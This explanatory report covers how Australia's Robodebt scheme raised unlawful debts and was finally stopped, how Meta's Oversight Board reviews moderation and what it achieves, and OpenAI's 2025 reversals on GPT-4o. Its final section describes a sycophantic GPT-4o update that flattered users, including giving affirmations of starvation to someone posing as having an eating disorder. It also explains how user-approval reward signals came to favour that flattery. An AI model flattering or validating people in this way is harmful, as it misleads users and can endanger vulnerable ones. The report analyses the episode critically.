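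Averaging gives the right answer for someone on the same wage all year. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission explained on the website Austaxpolicy that it tends to fail for casual workers, and for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. DHS had reason to know this before the scheme began. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The summary doesn't give the size of the differences, some of which may have been small.

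Before Robodebt, DHS picked out the most suspicious cases, and a compliance officer would often ask the claimant and the employer for more information. Robodebt left it to claimants to disprove the debt. If they did not reply, DHS assumed they had been overpaid. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond when DHS tried to contact them, so an assumption meant for a few uncooperative claimants was bound to affect many people.

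### The first complaints

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at DHS, warned managers in early 2016 that the process did not collect the information needed to investigate a case properly. In January 2017 Taylor wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns.

Public criticism was growing quickly by December 2016, after DHS had moved the process online. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, told the Parliament of Australia that the office received 331 complaints about these debts in the five months to March 2017. According to *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017), press reports put the error rate at 20%, or about 4,000 of the 20,000 notices that DHS sent each week.

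The 20% figure came from DHS's statement that about 80% of its first letters had ended in a debt. DHS denied that the other 20% were errors. The more serious problem was outside this dispute. The 80% included debts that people did not owe, which DHS had calculated by averaging their income.

Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for DHS, changed the system so that staff had to complete a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. From February to August 2017, DHS also stopped applying averaged figures to people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. The Australian Council of Social Service, a charity umbrella group, had objected both to averaging and to making claimants disprove their debts. The Royal Commission found that Tudge did nothing about either objection. The department could truthfully report that it had listened to complaints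 and improved the scheme, even though the fault that produced false debts remained.

### How the government defended the scheme

Ministers presented Robodebt as a way to recover taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. Pro Bono Australia reports that in early 2017 the minister insisted "the system is working well". DHS said it had not changed how it assessed income and used averaging only as a "last resort" when people failed to supply their pay details.

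There was some truth in this. Staff had used averaging before Robodebt, and claimants could in principle avoid it by entering their pay for each fortnight. But staff had seldom used it, and usually with the claimant's agreement and other evidence that the person's income was steady. Between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 financial years, the department used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of the debts it calculated, a high share for a last resort.

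The government also used the media against people who complained, sometimes singling out individuals. The Royal Commission called Tudge's use of claimants' information in the media an abuse of power. This probably deterred others from speaking to journalists, since the minister might respond with details of their cases.

### What the Ombudsman missed

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office opened an investigation in January 2017 and published its report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), that April. DHS accepted all eight of the report's recommendations, and the report led to changes in how the department communicated with claimants and handled their cases. According to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), better planning and testing could have reduced many of the problems.

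However, the Ombudsman's report also stated that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported. The system could do this only if DHS had the correct earnings for each fortnight, which averaging could not provide. On the day the report came out, Australian Greens' *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system* (2017) pointed out that DHS was still averaging the pay of people with irregular incomes.

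Officials had misled the investigators about whether averaging was legal. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare law, had advised the department that averaged debts might not be consistent with that law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of DSS, left this advice out of the department's first reply to the Ombudsman. DSS supplied the advice six days later, but falsely said that DHS had since changed its plans and that the advice no longer applied.

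The Ombudsman's office therefore had the advice before it published its report, and could have pressed harder. Instead it gave considerable weight to a letter in which the head of DSS, Finn Pratt, stated that the scheme complied with the law. Both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report, including Pratt's assurance, when critics questioned the scheme.

A follow-up investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) had a similar weakness. It reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations, but these concerned the online system's usability, transparency and fairness, so DHS could make progress on all of them and continue averaging. A draft had included a section on whether the scheme was legal. The Ombudsman removed it after Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at DHS, told the office that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Royal Commission found Leon's statement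 misleading.

### Why tribunal wins did not spread

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set aside a government decision and make a new one. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first level made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging and around 114 that accepted it. Roughly four in five of these decisions went against the department, which should have prompted a review of the whole scheme.

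In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, made one of the most important Robodebt rulings. Carney had asked DHS to answer legal questions and invited it to the hearing. DHS did not attend, and its written reply skipped two questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and told DHS to recalculate the claimant's debt from fortnightly pay records. The department's lawyers found no grounds for appeal. The official in charge of appeals later admitted they had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

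The ruling protected only one claimant from a debt based on averaged income, and DHS went on averaging other people's incomes. Similarly, in content moderation, a platform can restore one post but keep the rule it used to remove it.

A first-level ruling did not bind the tribunal in any other case. DHS could treat Carney's reasoning as one member's opinion, and could cite about 114 decisions that accepted averaging to argue that members disagreed. Those decisions were weak support because, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that the members who made them, unlike Carney, had not considered the relevant law.

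The tribunal also held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so claimants preparing an appeal could not look up how many others had won with the same argument. DHS knew about the earlier rulings but did not tell tribunal members about them in later cases. The Royal Commission considered this a breach of the government's duty to act fairly in legal cases. The head of DHS was not told about the rulings either, despite being legally required to take relevant tribunal decisions into account.

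An appeal to the tribunal's second level would usually have produced a public decision, and a further appeal could have taken the question to the Federal Court. But claimants who won had no reason to appeal, and that left the government to take those cases further. Claimants who lost could have appealed, but many probably had no lawyer and did not know about the other rulings.

The government said it did not appeal because it wanted to spare claimants a second hearing. That reason is reasonable in a single case but much less convincing across hundreds, because the government could have chosen one as a test case and paid the claimant's costs. The Royal Commission was also sceptical, partly because of a May 2018 memo in which a DHS lawyer advised against an appeal. The lawyer warned that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

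Carney had raised the problem publicly a month earlier. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) argued that the government had not defended its legal position before the tribunal or appealed the rulings, and asked whether it was avoiding a published decision. Carney wrote in an article for the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the government had "gamed" the tribunal.

Appeals would have corrected only a tiny part of the problem even if every claimant who went to the tribunal had won. The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, so 431 rulings is about one per thousand people. The Royal Commission described Robodebt as a systemic failure on which "individual recourse to review could make no impression".

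### The court cases that stopped averaging

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, which hears cases in public and can make legal rulings that apply to everyone. DHS recalculated the debt five days after she filed. The Royal Commission found that the government's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. Settling her debt would have left the court with less to decide.

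In March the government's solicitors advised, in a draft, that Masterton had good prospects of winning. They recommended getting a senior opinion before deciding what to do about the scheme, but DHS took five months to prepare the request and deliver it to the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer. Meanwhile DHS continued to raise debts by averaging. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, went to the Federal Court in June.

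In an opinion that arrived on 24 September 2019, the Solicitor-General rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. The minister now in charge, Stuart Robert, did not learn of the opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Later that month the government conceded Amato's case, and the court declared the debt invalid by consent.

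This was the first system change to deal with the central fault, 32 months after Carney's ruling. It protected people who had never complained, but did not by itself repay anyone who had already paid. The government did not apologise when it made the change. Leon told the Royal Commission that Robert had rejected a proposal to apologise and admit the error. Robert disputed parts of Leon's account, but the commission concluded that the government had no intention of doing either. The scheme closed completely on 30 June 2020.

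Amato's case probably succeeded because the government could no longer keep a defeat private. Its lawyers had also advised in October that it had no properly arguable defence. A tribunal loss cancelled one debt, but a court judgment against averaging threatened all of them.

### What the Royal Commission found

The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. It also found dishonesty and collusion to stop people discovering that the scheme had no legal basis.

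Officials often avoided a formal answer to the legal question. In January 2017, according to the commission, Campbell stopped staff from responding to an acting department head's request for legal advice. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers prepared a critical report on the scheme that year, but Campbell decided that the firm should not finish or deliver it. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. DSS paid the bill but left the opinion in draft, and a year later senior people who could have acted on it still had not seen it.

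By July 2017, Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor. The commission found that such deaths may have led to internal reviews of those cases, but did not lead either department to review the scheme as a whole.

Some of the Royal Commission's findings about individuals remain disputed. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found serious corrupt conduct by two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, a senior DHS official. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that it cleared the other four and decided not to refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court. The Royal Commission had concluded that Withnell deliberately misled the Cabinet, but the NACC was satisfied only that he had misled officials at DSS. Scott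 Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) that the NACC rejected the Royal Commission's finding that he had misled Cabinet. Averaging was unlawful however these disputes about personal blame are resolved.

### Debts, refunds and settlements

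The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In May 2020 it announced it would refund A$721 million. The refunds were smaller than the total because many people had not yet paid, and the government cancelled their debts.

Claimants had started a class action on the day Robert announced the end of averaging. The government settled it in 2020 for A$112 million, on top of the refunds and cancelled debts. After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known, the claimants' lawyers sought to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

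The scheme also failed to save the government money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Royal Commission put the actual savings at A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the 2025 settlement. Stopping early would have saved money and spared people distress, but a department that expected billions in savings had a strong incentive not to look for a reason to stop.

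### Which reforms are in force

The most direct reform concerns tribunal rulings. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Before the legislation passed, Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal, said the new one would have to publish any decision that its president considered legally significant or important for government policy. The president would also have to tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that emerged from its cases. A panel of senior members could take up an important case and require the agency to participate, and other members would then have to consider the panel's ruling when deciding similar cases.

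Kyrou believes that these rules would have led the tribunal to take steps against Robodebt by March 2017. That seems plausible, because the agency that lost no longer determines whether a ruling stays private. But the process still relies on the president to recognise which cases matter, and Kyrou acknowledges that a department could avoid a panel ruling. It might, for example, concede each case before the panel could decide it.

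The Royal Commission also recommended that agencies be legally required to help the Ombudsman's investigations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Such a requirement should make it harder for agencies to withhold legal advice, but it does not oblige them to follow the Ombudsman's recommendations.

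There has been less progress on automated decisions. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework, under which agencies would tell people when they used automation, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish their rules for independent experts to examine. It also suggested a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Three years later, in July 2026, the government was only beginning work on a framework, which the Attorney-General would lead, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

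In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review (Wright, 2026, *No more Robodebt*). OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill as still before parliament, so its safeguards are not yet law.

*‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that the employment department was about to resume some of the most severe penalties for welfare recipients under another automated welfare system. The department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy. It said it was making the "necessary IT changes" and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had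 dealt with the unlawful decisions.

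## Meta's Oversight Board: binding rulings and advisory recommendations

Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board's members, about 20 outside experts, can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta has promised to comply. They can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and software, which Meta may reject. Robodebt's tribunal rulings had a similar limit, since each cancelled one debt but left income averaging in use. But Meta has to respond publicly when the Board points out a wider fault.

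Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, while it faced a scandal over users' personal data and criticism for its part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Because Meta uses software to find and remove posts, an appeal about one post can expose a fault that affects thousands of others.

### Who runs the Board and how an appeal reaches it

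Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta funds a trust and selects the trustees, who formally appoint the Board's members from candidates the existing members have voted for. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. The trustees can dismiss members early for breaking the code of conduct but not for their rulings.

Users must first appeal to Meta. If that appeal fails, the person who posted the content or the person who reported it can appeal to the Board.

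| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| User appeals to the Board after Meta's final decision | 15 days |
| Board decides whether to take the case | Up to 90 days |
| Board rules on a standard case | 90 days, as a target |
| Board rules on an urgent case | Up to 30 days |
| Meta restores or removes the post | 7 days |
| Meta replies publicly to any recommendations | 60 days |

A standard case can therefore take more than six months. Meta can also refer cases to the Board. The Board cannot review some content, including private messages, anything on WhatsApp and listings on Facebook's marketplace.

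The Board hears very few appeals. A committee of its members picks cases that seem important or likely to set a precedent. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, puts the total at just over 200 decisions. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. Most of those appeals would never have gone on to the Board, but they give an idea of how many disputes it does not review.

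Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. Meta must reply to the Board's recommendations but does not have to follow them. The Board can ask for information beyond the basic history of a case, but Meta can decline if it considers the information unnecessary, too difficult to supply or legally sensitive.

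### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the cartoon's removal to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that Meta's reviewers have judged to break its rules. Meta converts each image into a string of data, called a hash. Software then uses the hashes to look for copies among new posts and sometimes old ones, without judging what the images mean.

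A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank meant for criminal organisations. Meta's requirement that two reviewers agree did not prevent this. The software then removed copies of the cartoon from other people's posts. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%).

The image nevertheless stayed in the bank. A successful appeal restored one person's post but did not change the list the software used. Anyone else whose copy was removed had to appeal separately.

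Meta had a system for spotting this kind of error. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's post, but a month later nobody had reviewed the image. The Board could not determine whether the engineers had told the people responsible for rechecking it, and Meta did not say when it would have dealt with the alert.

The Colombian user was one of the few who lost their appeal. Meta kept the post down under a different rule, about inciting violence. This second mistake made the case eligible for the Board, because people who win their appeal to Meta have nothing left to dispute. If Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the image could have reached the Board only through a referral from Meta.

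After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the cartoon again and found that it broke no rule. Meta restored the post about a month after removing it, took the image out of the bank, and reversed the remaining removals and the penalties it had imposed on users. When the Board formally overturned the removal in September 2022, the post had been back for about seven months, so the binding part of the ruling required no further action from Meta.

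The public still doesn't know how many posts the error affected. Meta told the Board but barred it from publishing the number, saying the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

The Board made three recommendations to prevent similar errors. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022) gives the company's responses to them.

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's answer |
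|---|---|
| Recheck banked images when many users appeal and win | Agreed in part, with gradual changes bank by bank |
| Set and meet time limits for removing wrongly banked images | Agreed to work towards standards for every bank, but not a single limit |
| Publish error rates for each content policy | Declined to publish them in this form |

One of the changes Meta described was an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops action on an image after a small number of successful appeals, provided they are a reasonable share of the total. If the threshold had been ten and the cartoon's removals were spread over time, many of the other 200 people who appealed successfully might never have lost their posts.

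The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, reports that Meta has since set up a team to manage the banks and a way to detect sudden "spikes" in wrongly banked content. The review gives no figures on how many errors these system changes have prevented, and outsiders have no good way to check because Meta declined to publish the error rates.

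### Counting what Meta has implemented

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). A response may be a refusal, so the count is a poor measure of how much has changed.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 317 recommendations, of which 74% were implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, things it already did. The last category need not involve any change. In its five-year review, published in December 2025, the Board stated more simply that Meta had "implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos wrote in July 2026 that Meta had adopted roughly 75% "either whole or in part". The three figures probably describe much the same mixture of finished, partial and promised work, so they don't show that three-quarters of the Board's proposals are fully in force. Meta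 had presumably declined, reframed or not yet answered most of the remaining 82 or so recommendations in the annual report.

The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* sorts recommendations into seven categories, a more careful record than the Board's headline figures suggest. A recommendation counts as fully implemented only if published information demonstrates the change. A separate category covers changes that Meta reports, or describes as existing practice, without publishing proof. Many recommendations also include their own test of implementation. For the first recommendation in the cartoon case, Meta had to tell the Board what rates of appeal and successful appeal would trigger a review, and confirm publicly that such reviews were active for every bank targeting forbidden content.

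The effects are harder to check. According to Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* (2025), impact assessments rely mainly on the company's internal data, although the Board examines some changes independently.

An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 has 89 entries, some of which combine several similar recommendations. Meta also uses its own labels here, marking 21 entries as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term work and two as having no further updates. The appendix covers only some of the 326 recommendations, so the two entries with no further updates don't represent all of Meta's refusals.

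"Complete" can also mean that Meta has finished working on a recommendation without meeting the Board's test. For example, the Board wanted former users of CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study posts on Meta's platforms, to get access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. The Board would consider this done once Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75% had got access in time. Meta launched a new application portal, refused to share the list for privacy reasons and marked the recommendation complete.

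### A change to the software and a refusal

Some recommendations have clearly changed how Meta's software works. In 2021 the Board found that automated systems were removing posts that raised awareness of breast cancer because they didn't account for text on the images. Meta responded with a new classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, to help Instagram recognise health content. Over 28 days in 2023, Meta sent an additional 1,000 posts about breast cancer to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically.

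The figure does not show how many of the 1,000 posts the reviewers allowed, or how many the software still wrongly removed.

By contrast, Meta refused to publish error rates for its matching banks, arguing that figures for the banks alone would confuse people because a later stage of its system may correct an early mistake. The argument has some merit, but the cartoon case shows why early mistakes matter. Later reviewers corrected 210 of them one at a time while the cause remained in place. Meta could have published the rates with its explanation.

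The results on AI-generated content are mixed. After recommendations from the Board, Meta began adding "AI info" labels to images, audio and video made or altered with AI. During 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and clicked on the labels of about six million, or less than 2%. People may notice a label without clicking on it, but these figures don't measure whether the labels stopped them from being deceived.

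In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), one of a Scottish councillor and one of a Muslim campaigner. It also made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Meta had been labelling deepfakes for two years by then. The Board called the company's rules on them "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*).

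### Could AI companies use the same model?

Yoshino and Lemos want the developers of the most advanced AI to set up similar bodies. They consider legislation necessary but too slow to keep up with the technology. They say a credible body needs independent members from around the world, standards that the company cannot rewrite for its own convenience, and published decisions that include reasons. The company should not be able to withdraw the body's funding or remove members whose decisions it dislikes.

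Yoshino and Lemos use Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as an example. The company has published a "constitution" of principles for Claude, and directors appointed by an independent trust make up most of its board. They say Anthropic has done more than many of its peers, but object that the trust's governing agreement is secret and that the constitution has no enforcement mechanism. An outside body could rule on whether the company had followed its own principles.

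Meta's record of obeying rulings supports their argument. In June 2023 the Board ordered it to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened political opponents with violence. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Yoshino recalled fearing that Hun Sen would shut down the country's internet or expel Facebook (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). Meta disagreed with the Board's reading of the speech but removed the video anyway.

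Critics reply that a body that hears so few cases cannot oversee a system used by billions of people. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) quotes one who wanted something "a lot bigger and a lot faster", with the power to change how Meta's platforms work. Kate Klonick, a law professor who observed the Board's creation from inside Meta, called the complaint about numbers misguided, since many appeals concern plain errors that Meta is happy to reverse. Yoshino said that the Board's recommendations had mattered more than its rulings. The cartoon case partly supports both views, since a single well-chosen appeal led to changes in the matching system. But if Yoshino is right, the Board has its main influence through recommendations, which Meta is free to ignore.

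Funding is a more immediate worry. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and Reuters reported in May 2026 that Meta had added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, welcomed the money and noted that it would go into an irrevocable trust, from which Meta cannot withdraw it. This prevents Meta from punishing a ruling by taking money back, but Meta can still stop adding to the trust. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* describes a significant cut in 2026, signs of further cuts in the next two years and a warning from Meta that it might stop paying after 2028. Platformer's sources also said that Meta had been referring fewer cases.

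Meta can also change its policies without consulting the Board. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme, relaxed its hate speech rules and stopped scanning proactively for less serious violations. In April, after the new rules had been in force for months, the Board criticised Meta for rushing the decision on fact-checking. It also made 17 recommendations about the wider overhaul, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reports that critics asked what the Board was for if Meta would make such decisions alone.

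The Board's defenders can answer that it judges Meta's rules against international human rights law, which the company cannot rewrite. Since then, Meta has also asked the Board for an opinion on extending Community Notes, the user-written corrections that replaced fact-checking, beyond the United States. The Board agreed to the request in November 2025. Asking before the launch is better than asking afterward, although the opinion does not bind Meta.

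Adapting the Board's design to AI raises a different problem, because a post stays the same while the Board considers it but a chatbot writes a new answer each time. Ordering one answer withdrawn would achieve little. A useful ruling would have to cover how the chatbot behaves in general, and the Board has no power to impose such a change even on Meta. Frazier, who teaches AI law, doubted that any single body would have the expertise, time and resources to judge decisions such as whether to release an AI agent that could replace thousands of workers. Yoshino and Lemos accept that the technical questions differ, but argue that the principles for limiting private power carry over. Secure funding and published reasons would probably carry over, but it is much less clear what an AI board should be able to order.

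Few other companies seem eager to try an oversight board. Klonick said that several other platforms had considered one and decided their reputations were not bad enough to need it. Yoshino expects AI companies to wait for a crisis too. In July 2026 the Board published its own tests of ten AI models, but Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

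### Europe's dispute bodies

Users in the European Union have a legal right to appeal. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires all but the smallest platforms to give reasons when they restrict content and to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. People who report content can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so platforms cannot leave them entirely to software. These rules cover moderation by both people and machines. The EU's AI Act has separate provisions on complaints.

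Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. Users do not have to show that their case would set a precedent, which the Oversight Board in effect requires. But these bodies cannot impose a binding settlement. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but may reject the result, and the user can then still go to court.

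Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, published a *Transparency Report* (2026) covering April 2025 to March 2026. In cases where platforms had removed posts under their rules on restricted goods and services, the Centre disagreed with the removal about 65% of the time. People with a good case are more likely to pursue it, so this is not the platforms' overall error rate, but it suggests that many users still have a valid complaint after the platform has made its decision.

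A user whose post Meta has wrongly removed is therefore more likely to get a hearing from a European dispute body, but Meta has to restore the post only if the Oversight Board or a court orders it. Neither the Board nor the dispute bodies can make Meta change the software behind the removal. Appeals Centre Europe says its work is starting to reveal patterns of flawed enforcement, which could help others press for such changes.

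Reviewers often cannot tell whether an account suspension was a mistake, or whether the same mistake has led to other suspensions, because they cannot see what the user posted. In the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content at issue. The Oversight Board began reviewing account bans only in 2026, as a pilot, and by June it had raised "serious questions" about Meta's process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

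## ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026: a company changing its product after user protest

OpenAI develops and operates ChatGPT, so it can change the chatbot for everyone within hours. It reversed course twice in 2025 after users protested on social media and journalists covered the story. The company made both decisions itself, with no tribunal or oversight board involved.

Both protests concerned GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI launched in May 2024 and used as ChatGPT's default for the next 15 months. Users objected in April 2025 that an update had made the model flatter them, and in August that OpenAI had taken it away.

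### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April. In its *Model Release Notes*, it advertised "subtle changes" that made the model better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. Users soon found that the model praised or agreed with almost anything. This fault is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear even when it is false or harmful. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

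By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called the fault "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists planning to cover it.

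The protest may not have been the only reason for OpenAI's decision, since the company says it was also watching usage and internal signals. In June it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Companies can therefore catch some faults without waiting for users to protest, if they monitor the right things.

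OpenAI changed the system by restoring the old version, but this did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. OpenAI published two reviews of the episode, but neither includes a measurement of how much less the restored version flattered people.

### What OpenAI's reviews found

The first review, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explained how this had happened.

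During training, the model writes several answers to a prompt. OpenAI scores them using *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

To see why the balance between signals matters, suppose there are only two, quality and user approval, each scored out of ten.

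| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 8 | 6 |
| User approval | 4 | 9 |
| Total if quality counts for 80% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Total if quality counts for 60% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The answers are the same in both cases, but the second weighting trains the model to flatter. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. A thumbs-down is a small complaint, so a channel for reporting bad answers to OpenAI had probably helped to produce them.

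Before the update's release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

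The trial users could hardly have warned the company, because flattery is pleasant to receive.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the figures looked good. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try an update early, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

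### The protest over GPT-4o's removal

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025) writes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that one aim was to spare people a confusing menu, since GPT-5 would choose how to handle each request. Users posted many complaints on Reddit and gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer called it the largest user backlash in the company's history.

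The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying customers, whose plans started at $20 a month, could select it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. People on the free plan did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), he admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people relied on for their work.

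Even paying customers did not always get the model they had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation.

The protesters had several grievances. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studies 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and felt that without GPT-4o it was no longer Rui. Another had used the model as a creative partner in a business and lost access to it overnight.

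Wu collected 61,846 posts made under the hashtag up to March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, and about 1% wanted compensation or another specific remedy. These shares are approximate because an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts by demand, and Wu has not yet checked that sorting against human judgement.

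The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, and those in Wu's came from 6,270. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so Wu's figure is roughly one account for every 110,000 users. Wu's count leaves out people who protested on Reddit or in replies to other people's posts, but the protesters were still a tiny, self-selected minority.

### What people want and what is good for them

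In April users wanted a less flattering model, while many of the August protesters missed GPT-4o's warmth. These wishes can be consistent, since a person can be kind and still disagree with a friend. But it is hard to tell from ratings and angry posts whether people miss kindness or being agreed with.

Days before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Users who had become dependent on it would probably be among the most upset to lose it. Their distress is good evidence that sudden removal hurts people, but it is little evidence of whether continued use would help them. One user in Lai's study wrote on X that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression. That may be true, but readers can't tell from a post how that person would have fared with a different model.

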